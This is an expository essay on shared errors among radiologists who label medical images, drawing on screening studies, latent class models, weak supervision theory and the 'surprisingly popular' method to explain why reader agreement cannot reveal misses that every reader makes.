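In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 screening mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each mammogram without seeing each other's decision. If either found it suspicious, the program recalled the woman for further tests.

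The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader's additional recalls led to another 82. Six more cancers were found only because the mammographer, who takes the images, had flagged them and a supervising radiologist agreed. Another 162 women learned they had cancer after a negative screening and before their next one, due two years later. These are called interval cancers, and they bring the total to 866.

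The first reader found 616 of the 866, or 71%, and missed 250. If the second reader had been equally good and the misses independent, the second reader would have found about 178 of those 250 (71%), but actually found 82.

Both readers missed 168 cancers, or 19.4% of the total. With independent misses it would have been 0.289², or 8.3%. The correlation is therefore

(0.194 − 0.083) / (0.289 × 0.711) ≈ 0.54

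At this correlation, even an unlimited number of readers would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The calculation assumes that both readers were equally sensitive, because Coolen and colleagues count only the cancers that the second reader added. That assumption is plausible, since both readers came from the same team.

A much larger Norwegian study makes that assumption unnecessary. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analyzed the records of 487,118 women. Both radiologists had flagged 2,327 of the cancers that screening detected, and only one had flagged another 697. Both had scored the mammogram as negative in 735 of the 911 interval cancers.

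These three counts give an average sensitivity of 71% and a correlation of 0.55, almost exactly the Dutch figures. The counts leave out 176 interval cancers in women whom at least one radiologist had flagged but the program dismissed or cleared after further tests. Counting all 176 as found by one radiologist would lower the correlation to 0.47.

Such a correlation is hard to interpret if readers can see each other's decisions. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021) studied 1.1 million women in England, where some centers hide the first reader's decision from the second and others don't. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Visible decisions therefore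 seem to make readers agree more on recalls without making them share more misses. The Dutch radiologists couldn't see each other's decisions, but both could see the mammographer's opinion, which may have made their readings somewhat more alike.

The Dutch readers also seem to have raised many of the same false alarms. The first reader recalled 2,312 women who turned out not to have cancer, and the second recalled another 530. If both readers raised the same number of false alarms, they shared about 1,782, compared with about 54 if their false alarms were independent. Many of these recalls were reasonable, because a harmless lump can look suspicious enough to justify one. A model trained on these readings would still learn to flag such lumps.

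### What the counts imply for a model

As a simple illustration, suppose every reader misses the same group of cancers, and each reader independently misses a fixed share of the rest. The Dutch counts then imply that the shared group is about 18% of all cancers and that each reader misses 13% of the others. The Norwegian counts also give 18% and 13%.

A model that averaged perfectly would find all the cancers in the second group, or 82% of the total, compared with 71% for one reader. One reader misses 29% of the cancers. About 11 of those 29 percentage points would be individual error that averaging removes, and the other 18 would be shared error.

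This is only an illustration. It assumes that the two readers are equally sensitive, that they miss cancers independently within each group and that all 866 cancers were present at screening. It also assumes that the model learns the call rates exactly, can distinguish the two groups and uses a cutoff of 0.5.

The division into these two groups matters as much as the other assumptions. The Dutch counts fit equally well if 20% of readers find each cancer in one group (30% of the total) and 93% find each of the rest. A model with a cutoff of 0.5 would then find only 70% of the cancers, slightly fewer than a single reader. Lowering the cutoff could recover many of the others, because 20% is far above the rate at which readers recall healthy women.

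Two readings per image can't distinguish between these possibilities, but more could. Ribli, Horváth and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, cite a study in which performance kept improving as more readers were combined, even beyond ten. If each cancer were either missed by every reader or caught by 87% of them, combining a few readers would achieve nearly all of the possible gain in detection. The continued improvement fits better with many cancers being caught by somewhere between 0 and 87% of readers, although some of it may come from fewer false alarms.

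### How many of the missed cancers were visible

The largest uncertainty is whether the interval cancers were visible on the screening mammograms. Some grew after the screening, and others were present but did not show on the image. A radiologist who passes such an image as normal has not overlooked anything, and no model could do better with the same image.

If all the interval cancers are left out, the first reader missed 88 cancers and the second found 82 of them, leaving only 6 that both missed. But this errs in the other direction and undercounts shared misses. A cancer that both radiologists overlooked usually surfaces as an interval cancer or at the next screening, so the exclusion itself removes most of the shared misses.

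Researchers can narrow the range by reviewing the old mammograms. In *Interval breast cancer characteristics before, during and after the transition* (van Bommel, Weber and colleagues, 2017), two experienced radiologists reviewed interval cancers from the same Dutch region. Among 139 women with two previous digital screenings, they judged that the screening radiologists had missed 28.1% of the cancers. Another 14.4% had shown minimal signs, and 57.6% had not been visible.

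Applying these shares to the 162 interval cancers gives about 46 missed cancers and 23 with minimal signs. The table repeats the calculation with different groups of cancers. The last column assumes, as in the illustration, that every reader misses one group entirely.

| Cancers included | Missed by both readers | Correlation | One reader finds | Perfect averaging finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 866 | 168 | 0.54 | 71% | 82% |
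| Without the invisible ones | 75 | 0.34 | 80% | 92% |
| Also without those showing minimal signs | 52 | 0.25 | 82% | 95% |
| Only those found through screening | 6 | −0.06 | 88% | 100% |

Averaging finds the same number of additional cancers, about 95, in each of the first three rows, because that number depends only on the 616 and the 82. The rows differ in how many cancers averaging still misses. If the review is right, about 5% to 8% of the visible cancers are missed by every reader, not 18%.

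Even that could be too high. The counts in the third row fit equally well if a third of the cancers have a call rate of 55% and the rest have one of 96%. Then no cancer would be missed by most readers, and a model could in principle find them all. In the first row, the correlation is too high for every call rate to be above one half.

Hindsight can push the estimates in the opposite direction. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer, and where, find signs they would otherwise have ignored. In *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, Houssami and Hunter (2017) report that reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers classified more of them as visible than reviewers who did not. Houssami and Hunter estimate that, across studies, radiologists had missed about 20% to 25% of interval cancers.

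In one review that Houssami and Hunter describe, three Italian radiologists reread the screening mammograms of 130 women with interval cancers, mixed with normal ones, without knowing which were which. Of the women with cancer, 55% were recalled by none of the three, 24% by only one, and 22% by two or more. Screening had passed all of these women's mammograms as negative, so most of the new readers disagreed with the original result for about a fifth of them. The cancers in that fifth probably had fairly high call rates, and the original readers may have missed them by chance. The cancers that only one reviewer recalled look more like partial shared misses. However, the reviewers may have been more alert than usual, since their set contained far more cancers than a normal day's work.

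The timing of diagnosis also fits the idea that interval cancers are a mixture of missed cancers and new ones, because cancers found later have had more time to develop since screening. In a Dutch review of 800 interval cancers, which Houssami and Hunter also summarize, reviewers classified 31.3% of those diagnosed in the first year after screening as missed, compared with 19.1% in the second year.

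A trial in Oslo relied less on interval cancers because it used a better imaging technique. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports on 24,301 women who had both an ordinary mammogram and tomosynthesis, which images the breast in three dimensions. Four radiologists independently read each woman's images, two using only the mammogram (one with computer assistance) and two also using tomosynthesis.

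The four readers together found cancer in 230 women. Of the two who read mammograms, one found 146 of these cancers and the other 152, for a combined 175. Both missed the other 55, about twice the 28 expected if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was 0.51. In a later review, four radiologists concluded that readers should have caught 27 of the 55 on the mammogram, and that 9 were invisible even in hindsight. They also reviewed 51 interval cancers and concluded that readers should have caught 6 on the mammogram. Counting only the cancers that readers should have caught, the correlation is 0.39.

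This is a little higher than the adjusted Dutch figures of 0.25 to 0.34. All of these estimates depend on reviewers' opinions about what counts as visible, but each shows readers missing the same visible cancers much more often than they would by chance.

Tomosynthesis also turned many shared misses into individual ones. Of the 55 cancers that both mammogram readers missed, both tomosynthesis readers found 25, and only one of them found each of the other 30. The reviewers judged that all 30 were visible enough on tomosynthesis for the other reader to have caught them too. Labelers who used tomosynthesis would therefore call these cancers much more often.

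### How much the choice of readers matters

Radiologists also differ in how many cancers they find. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed eight radiologists who read 106,093 mammograms in the southern Netherlands. Their average sensitivity was 63.9%, but individuals ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. As Pinsky and colleagues found in lung screening, the radiologists who flagged more suspected cancers also found more of the actual cancers. Years of screening experience had no apparent connection with sensitivity.

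This spread is large enough to matter to patients, but it explains little of why a particular cancer is missed. Even if half the radiologists had been at the bottom of the range and half at the top, the difference between them would account for only about 6% of the variance in whether a reader finds a cancer. Most of the variance comes from differences among the cancers, chance, and the kinds of cancer each radiologist tends to overlook.

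A reader's profession may matter more than the individual. In the same study, pairs of radiographers, the technicians who take the mammograms, also read every image. Adding a second radiologist and letting the two settle disagreements raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. Adding two radiographers instead, and acting on everything they flagged, raised it to 75.2%.

The comparison is biased in favor of the radiographers. They referred many more healthy women, there were two of them, and the second radiologist could sometimes see the first one's decision. But the radiographers flagged 20 cancers that the radiologists did not refer and that later surfaced as interval cancers. They did so without hindsight, so other people could see at least some of what both radiologists missed. Mixing radiographers' labels into a training set could raise both the call rates for such cancers and the number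 of false alarms.

### Why readers overlook the same things

*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* divides the causes of overlooked lesions into the lesion's visibility and the reader's performance. Visibility depends on how strongly the lesion stands out from the surrounding noise. Low contrast affects every reader, so it produces shared misses. In the Norwegian data, the invasive tumors that both radiologists flagged had a median diameter of 14 millimeters, compared with 11 for those that only one flagged.

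Some cancers are hard to notice because the whole image looks normal. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) had radiologists review earlier mammograms of 729 Australian patients, which two readers had passed as normal. The radiologists judged that the readers had missed a visible cancer in 24.8% of cases. An earlier study they cite measured the overall texture and density of such images. A program using those measurements could barely distinguish the missed cancers from normal mammograms (AUC 0.53).

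Jiang and colleagues suggest that radiologists rely too much on the overall impression of an image. If so, training more radiologists to read the same way would not prevent these misses. Two AI models whose training set included biopsy-proven cancers also did somewhat worse on these cancers, finding 83% and 80% of those in the missed group, compared with 90% and 87% of the others.

Rarity probably adds to the problem. The Dutch program detected cancer in about one of every 140 women, so its radiologists had good reason to expect each image to be normal. What people know and expect influences what they perceive, and readers in the same program have similar expectations. Readers are therefore more likely to overlook a rare finding, and the model also has fewer training labels for it to average.

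Finding one abnormality can also make radiologists less likely to notice another, as *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes. Researchers call this satisfaction of search. If most readers stop looking carefully once they have found a large tumor, most labels will omit a small nodule beside it. A model trained on those labels could learn not to mark small nodules when a large tumor is present.

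Other lapses of attention are more individual. In the Oslo trial, the mammogram readers missed 28 star-shaped or distorted-looking cancers that only one of the two tomosynthesis readers caught. In 13 of these cases, the tomosynthesis reader who missed the cancer had spent less time on the images than readers typically spent on a healthy woman's images.

Inattention can also affect most readers at once. In a 2013 experiment, researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 did not mention the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. The gorilla was dark, so it looked quite different from the bright nodules they were searching for.

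Four of the 24 radiologists reported the gorilla, a call rate of about 17%, so a label set by majority vote would have left it out. The radiologists had no medical reason to look for a gorilla, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they miss real disease. Later experiments have used unexpected findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass.

The cause in this case was the task, which was the same for everyone. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* gives a more ordinary example. A lung nodule is the main target when a doctor is looking for cancer, but an incidental finding when the doctor is checking for pneumonia. If organizers ask all their readers to label pneumonia and later reuse the images as "normal" examples for a nodule detector, the readers may have missed the same nodules largely because of their instructions, rather than because the nodules were hard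 to see.

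## Why agreement among readers cannot reveal a shared error

The Dutch and Norwegian researchers had to know which women later developed cancer to count the cancers that both radiologists missed. They could not have counted them from the readings alone, because any set of labels is consistent with more than one set of correct diagnoses.

### The same labels under two truths

Write reader j's label as L_j(x) = f(x) + e_j(x), where f(x) is the truth and e_j(x) is the reader's whole error: the shared error, the reader's lean and the noise. Now add any function h(x) to the truth and subtract it from every reader's error:

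L_j(x) = [f(x) + h(x)] + [e_j(x) − h(x)]

The labels stay exactly the same. Suppose five readers look at an X-ray and none of them marks a nodule.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error if the image is normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error if it contains a nodule | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Either all five readers are right or all five have missed a nodule. Here h(x) is 1. If reader 5 had marked the image, we could tell from the labels that someone was wrong, but not whether it was reader 5 or the other four.

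h(x) can differ from image to image. In a collection of 100,000 X-rays, it could be 1 for every nodule behind a rib and 0 everywhere else. Adding readers from the same population only adds columns to the table. Of the parts of a reader's error, h(x) changes only the shared error b(x), so labels can reveal leans and noise but never b(x). Learning b(x) takes either an assumption about how readers err or an observation that would come out differently if the truth were different.

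### What kappa measures

Researchers often report how well two readers agree as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (A − B) / (1 − B)

A is the share of images on which the readers agree. B is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of positive labels at random. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, one observer answers "yes" in 20 of 100 cases and another always answers "no". They agree on 80 cases, but B is also 0.8, so kappa is 0.

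Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays contain a nodule and no reader raises a false alarm. One pair of readers finds the same 50 nodules and misses the same 50, which gives a kappa of 1. In another pair, each reader independently finds 80 nodules. Both find 64, each finds 16 that the other missed, and both miss 4, so they agree on 968 images. The agreement expected by chance is 0.08² + 0.92², or about 0.853, so kappa is about 0.78. The first pair has the higher kappa, although each of its readers misses two and a half times as many nodules.

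### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a way to estimate each reader's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. The procedure usually starts with the majority vote as a guess at the truth. It compares each reader with this guess to estimate how often the reader misses findings and raises false alarms. It then recalculates the probability that each image contains a finding, giving more weight to readers who appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

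The calculation treats readers' errors as independent once the truth is known. With three readers, the probability that all three mark an image is then

p s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − p) a₁a₂a₃

where p is the share of images with a finding, s is a reader's sensitivity and a is a reader's false-alarm rate. Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations of labels.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays contain a nodule. Readers A and B trained together, and they find the same 100 nodules and miss the same 100. Reader C trained elsewhere and finds 90 of the nodules they found and 90 of those they missed. No reader marks an image without a nodule. All three readers therefore mark 90 images, only A and B mark 10, only C marks 90, and nobody marks the other 810.

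| | Actual | Dawid and Skene's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a nodule | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of A and B | 50% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of C | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate of C | 0% | 10% |

Readers A and B never disagree, so anyone who assumes that readers err independently must conclude that A and B make no errors. The 90 nodules that only C found then count as false alarms, and C, the best reader, appears to be the worst.

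Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern in simulations with less extreme dependence. Readers who erred together appeared more accurate than they were, and an independent reader appeared less accurate. The estimated share of people with the disease was usually too high when the true share was below half. In the example, the estimate is too low because A and B share only misses. Shared false alarms raise it because the procedure counts them as disease. Torrance considered the method most dangerous when a disease is rare and false alarms are common, as in many screening programs.

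A poor fit between the formula and the labels could show researchers that the assumption is wrong, but they cannot test the fit with only three readers, because the labels provide seven independent counts and the formula has seven unknowns. Four readers provide 15 counts for nine unknowns, which makes a test possible, but it would still not detect nodules that every reader misses. If every reader misses the same 100 nodules and independently finds 90% of another 100, the labels are the same as if only the second 100 existed. The estimated sensitivity is then 90%, while the true sensitivity is 45%, however many readers there are.

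Statisticians have extended the method to allow for dependent errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 people who each took five tests, four of which could err together. In their model, an unobserved trait of each person, such as disease severity, raises or lowers the sensitivity of all four related tests. Treating dependent errors as independent biased the estimates. The researchers recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduced precision only slightly.

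This helps with partial shared misses, but it requires an assumption about how the trait varies between people. Each added dependence adds an unknown, and Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that the data may then no longer give a unique answer. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, analysts need to know which tests depend on each other, ideally from an understanding of how the tests work.

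The same ambiguity affects methods that estimate readers' errors while training a model. Tanno and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of error rates and true labels can fit the same data perfectly. Their method picks the combination that attributes the most error to the readers. They prove this choice is correct if readers, on average, give the correct category more often than any particular wrong one. The proof also assumes that errors don't depend on the image, which isn't true for X-rays.

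### Two worlds that call for opposite choices

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied this problem for several weak supervisors whose labels train one student. Subtracting one supervisor's label from another's cancels the truth and leaves only the difference between the two errors. Disagreements therefore reveal how each supervisor's error differs from the group's average error, but not the average itself.

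An error common to all supervisors matters when choosing among them. Suppose one supervisor measures cysts 2 milliliters above the group's average and another measures them 2 milliliters below it. The second is exactly right if the average is 2 milliliters too high, and the first is exactly right if it is 2 milliliters too low. They disagree by 4 milliliters in both cases, so comparing their measurements can't show which one is right.

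Li and Cai construct two worlds that have the same unlabeled data and the same labels from each supervisor. Each image has three independent features, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 labels it 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2.

The correct answer is ½u + v in the first world and −½u − v in the second. If all three features are +1, the supervisors give 4 and −2 in both worlds, while the correct answer is 1.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second.

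The features are independent and average zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference from the truth. In the first world, supervisor 1 differs from the truth by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student differs from the truth by 1.5u + z − v, so its error is 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25.

| Mean squared error | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
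| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Someone who has only supervisor 1 should use its answers directly in the first world and train a student on them in the second. With both supervisors, the student does best when trained on a mixture of their labels, with supervisor 1 weighted 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. Each world's best mixture gives an error of 2 in that world and 3 in the other. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds. Without correct labels, no procedure can guarantee a lower expected error in both, even with unlimited unlabeled images.

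### What a few correct labels add

If these were the only two possible worlds, one correct, noise-free label would be enough to tell them apart. In practice, the truth could be almost anything, but the decisions depend on only a few averages. Choosing the mixture in this example requires the average product of the truth and u, which is ½ in the first world and −½ in the second. Choosing between supervisor 1 and its student requires the average product of the truth and v, which is 1 or −1. One can estimate both averages from a modest set of correct labels.

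For choosing a mixture, Li and Cai prove that the expected loss compared with the best mixture is at most

V d / n

In this bound, n is the number of correct labels, V is a limit on their average squared size, and d is the number of independent comparisons between students that are still open. Because d is at most one less than the number of supervisors, it can't exceed 4 with five supervisors, even if the student has millions of parameters.

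The number of correct labels needed to choose between a supervisor and its student depends on how close their errors are. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. It also depends on whether several choices rely on the same unknown average. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the choices relied on one average, about 100 to 110 correct labels were enough to get them all right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 choices or 256. When each choice relied on a different average, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 choices to 749 for 256.

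These results cover squared error and students whose output is a linear function of their training labels, and all the experiments used artificial data. Li and Cai also assume that the images with correct labels are a random sample, and they warn that such a sample may never include rare cases. If one kind of nodule appears in one of every 1,000 X-rays, a random sample of 1,000 correctly labeled X-rays has a 37% chance of including none with that nodule. Organizers who suspect a shared miss on rare images would have to seek out those images.

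### Scoring a model against its readers' consensus

Developers rarely have correct labels for a whole test set, so they often use a consensus of readers as the reference standard. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, for example, scored both a program and practicing radiologists against the majority vote of three chest specialists. If the reference readers tend to miss the same findings as the readers who labeled the training data, a model that repeats those misses is scored as correct.

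The earlier example has 100 clear lesions that 90% of readers mark and 50 subtle ones that 30% mark. This version adds 850 normal images that nobody marks. A large panel's majority vote marks only the clear lesions. One model copies that vote, and another finds every lesion.

| | Scored against the consensus | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 90 of 100 found, 15 false alarms | 105 of 150 found, no false alarms |
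| Model that copies the consensus | 100 of 100 found, no false alarms | 100 of 150 found, no false alarms |
| Model that finds every lesion | 100 of 100 found, 50 false alarms | 150 of 150 found, no false alarms |

Measured against the readers' consensus, the model that copies it is perfect and appears to outperform the individual readers, though it finds fewer real lesions than the average reader does. The better model appears to raise 50 false alarms, but all 50 are real lesions that the consensus missed. A larger test set labeled the same way would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

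Relying on a single trusted expert or test causes a similar problem. Walter and Irwig warn that treating a senior clinician as error-free biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, the supposedly perfect test missed 35% of infections. Treating its results as the truth made the other tests' specificity look at least 10% lower than it was, because many of their correct positives counted as false alarms.

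Krause and colleagues found that the reference standard can hide a real improvement in a network. Their original retinopathy network used photographs at 299 by 299 pixels, where a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 by 779 pixels, it fills about seven. Higher resolution improved the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease by only about 1% when they scored the network against the majority vote of three retina specialists. Against the grades that the same specialists agreed on after discussion, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. The majority vote had recorded no disease in 58 of the 125 mild cases, so learning to detect microaneurysms did little to improve the network's score against that vote.

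The choice of reference mattered less for moderate or worse disease, where the final network had an AUC of 0.986 against either standard. The discussion was also limited, because the specialists reviewed only images on which at least two of them had disagreed. If all three had overlooked the same microaneurysm and given the same grade, they would not have discussed the image.

### Evidence from outside the labels

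Tissue samples can reveal misses that comparing readers would not. In *Preoperative prediction of lymphatic metastasis in rectal cancer using a fusion model*, two experienced radiologists judged from MRI scans whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists found cancer in the lymph nodes of 52 of the 127 patients. One radiologist had missed 21 of these patients and the other had missed 15. The radiologists often disagreed (kappa 0.241), but comparing their readings could not have established how many patients each had missed.

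Doctors seldom biopsy a patient whose scan everyone considers normal, so biopsies are scarcest where all readers may have missed something. Pathologists also disagree with one another. Following patients over time covers people who never had a biopsy, but it can take years, and as the interval cancers showed, it is often unclear whether a disease was visible on the original image or developed later. Some developers train models on such outcomes instead of readers' labels.

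A second imaging method can reveal what the first one misses. Krause and colleagues had their graders identify diabetic macular edema, a swelling in the center of the retina, from fatty deposits visible in ordinary photographs. A proper diagnosis generally requires stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography, which images the retina in cross-section. Graders who rely on the deposits will all miss a swelling that occurs without them. However, the second method also misses some things, and people still have to interpret its images. The second method may also reveal disease that left no trace in the original image, and a model given only that image can't be expected to find it.

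Readers with different training are easier to find. If two groups label the same images, the difference between their average labels is the difference between their shared errors. This is how the Dutch radiographers found cancers that both radiologists had missed. But the difference doesn't show which group is right, so someone still has to check the disputed images by other means. Any error that both groups share cancels out and stays hidden.

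*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to get more information from the same readers by also asking them to predict how others will answer. Its example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered.

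Suppose 60% of people would say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it is not, and 90% would if it is. People who know these figures but not the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, and the method selects it. Prelec and colleagues call this the "surprisingly popular" answer and prove that it is the best answer given the available evidence if respondents reason ideally in this way.

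Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and the same confidence levels but opposite correct answers. As with the five readers' labels, the responses are consistent with more than one correct answer.

In principle, readers' predictions of how many colleagues will mark an image could identify the nodule that only 30% of readers mark. Suppose readers who don't notice it expect 3% of their colleagues to mark the image, and readers who do notice it expect 40%. The average prediction is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 14%. The actual 30% is higher, so the surprisingly popular answer is "nodule", although most readers didn't mark one.

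Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions, where it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. In one test, 25 dermatologists judged photographs of 80 skin lesions with known biopsy results. The method agreed with the truth better than a majority vote did in this test and in all the others.

A test on art prices shows why the surprisingly popular method can help when a finding is rare. Art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional was right 30% of the time, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward a low price, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Radiologists who know that most scans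 are normal may lean toward "normal" in the same way.

The method needs several readers per image and an extra question for each reader, so it can't repair an existing set of single-reader labels. It is also sensitive to poor predictions when few readers mark an image. If 3% of readers mark a normal X-ray by mistake but readers expect only 1% to do so, the surprisingly popular answer is a nodule that isn't there. The method also fails when every reader misses a nodule. They have no reason to predict anything different from what they would for a normal image, so neither their labels nor their predictions reveal the error.

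## Models compared with the people who labeled their data

To find out whether a model is better than the people who labeled its data, someone has to judge both. A judge who shares the labelers' mistakes would count those mistakes as correct, so researchers have tried judges who differ from the labelers, such as specialists with more training, a panel of colleagues or the patients themselves.

### Brain tumors outlined by technicians

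For about 15 years, technicians at the Mayo Clinic have been outlining brain tumors on MRI scans for research. In *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors*, Mitchell, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 641 of these scans and kept another 100 for testing. Twenty neuroradiologists saw the network's outline and the technicians' outline of the same tumor side by side, without knowing which was which. They scored each from 0 (no overlap with the visible tumor) to 10 (a perfect match).

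The network's outlines scored 7.31 on average and the technicians' 6.97. On the scale, 6 is a good match and 8 is a very good one, so a difference of 0.34 is small. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00007), although the 400 comparisons covered only 100 tumors, with four neuroradiologists scoring each. Random variation in scores usually makes an average less certain without making it smaller, so the variation in the neuroradiologists' scoring is not a strong reason to think that the true difference is probably larger, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

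The technicians' outlines were better than ordinary single-reader labels because an experienced supervisor, who was not a neuroradiologist, had reviewed each one before it entered the database. The review probably removed some careless mistakes, which makes the network's lead more impressive.

Some scans had outlines from several technicians, which the researchers merged. With three or more outlines, they took a majority vote for each voxel. With two, they kept only the area that both technicians had marked, which makes the tumor outline smaller. If 60% of technicians would include a voxel at the edge of a tumor, the overlap of two outlines includes it only 36% of the time. On such scans, the neuroradiologists may have marked the technicians down for leaving out an area that one of them had correctly included. The network learned from labels with the same bias, so it's hard to say whether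 the merging favored the network or the technicians.

On one test scan, the technician had marked bright patches around the brain's ventricles, which usually come from small blood vessel disease rather than a tumor, and the network left them out. On another, the technician had left out the tumor's core, which brightens after an injection of contrast dye, and the network included it. These look like individual errors, which the network could average out because most of its training labels did not contain them.

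On one scan, the technician and the network both missed areas that brighten with the dye. This is consistent with the network inheriting an error shared by the people who labeled its data, but it could have made the mistake on its own. On a different scan, it failed to outline large bright areas that the technician had marked.

Neuroradiologists are trained differently from technicians, so they could notice an error that all the technicians make. Their scores therefore reflect both individual and shared error, but a single score for each outline can't separate the two. To separate them, researchers would need several technicians to outline the same test scans independently, and could then check whether the network's errors occur where most of the technicians err. Merging the outlines removed the disagreements needed for this check.

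### One neurologist's marks and a later consensus

Multiple sclerosis can cause lesions in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, where they are hard to see on MRI. In *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection*, Gordaliza, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained models on scans of 39 patients, on which one neurologist had marked all the lesions. The same neurologist marked the scans of 30 test patients, and two colleagues then reviewed those marks, adjusted the outlines and added lesions the neurologist had missed.

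The best model learned only from the neurologist's marks, but it agreed better with the corrected marks in the consensus (median F1 0.667) than with the neurologist's own (median F1 0.615; p = 0.04 for the difference).

This tells us roughly how many of the overlooked lesions the model found. If a model correctly detects D lesions in a patient, raises A false alarms and misses M lesions, then

F1 = 2D / (2D + A + M)

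Suppose the reviewers add k lesions, of which the model had already marked m. Those m marks change from false alarms to detections, and the score becomes

(2D + 2m) / (2D + A + M + k)

The new score is higher only if m/k, the share of the lesions overlooked by the neurologist that the model found, is more than half the old F1. For a patient with an old F1 of 0.615, that share must have been more than about 31%. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the adjusted outlines may also have turned some near misses into matches.

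However, the result does not show that the model was more accurate than the neurologist. The consensus started from the neurologist's marks, and the final joint review removed none of them. If all of them remained in the consensus, the neurologist had no false alarms by that standard and would score below 0.667 only if they had missed more than half of the lesions.

When one person labels all the data, their usual mistakes count as shared error, and only their random mistakes can cancel out. The model could therefore find lesions of a kind the neurologist usually marks but happened to overlook. In two of the cases that Gordaliza and colleagues illustrate, the reviewers added a lesion that none of the models had found. The neurologist may usually miss lesions like these, but two illustrations can't show how common this was.

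### Testing against one reader or two

Breast density is the share of the breast made up of dense tissue, which raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumors on a mammogram. Squires, Harkness and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of variable labels on deep learning models*, used about 157,000 mammograms from a study in which two readers independently estimated the density of each image, from 0 to 100%. The researchers trained models on either the average of the two scores or the individual scores, and tested them against both.

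| Training labels | Typical error against the average of two readers | Typical error against one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two readers | 9.38 points | 11.62 points |
| Individual readers | 9.44 points | 11.63 points |

Training on the noisier individual scores made almost no difference, as one would expect with so many images. Testing against those scores made the same models look much worse, because the test counted one reader's deviations from the usual opinion as the model's errors.

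From these figures we can estimate whether the model was closer to the readers' average opinion than the readers themselves were. Let D² be the model's mean squared distance from the average score that the whole population of readers would give, and let v be the variance of one reader's score around that average. If the two readers' deviations are independent, the squared error is D² + v against one reader and D² + v/2 against the average of two:

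D² + v = 11.62² ≈ 135

D² + v/2 = 9.38² ≈ 88

This gives v ≈ 94 and D² ≈ 41, so a single reader is typically about 9.7 points from the average opinion and the model about 6.4 points. These distances, like any comparison among readers, give no information about shared error.

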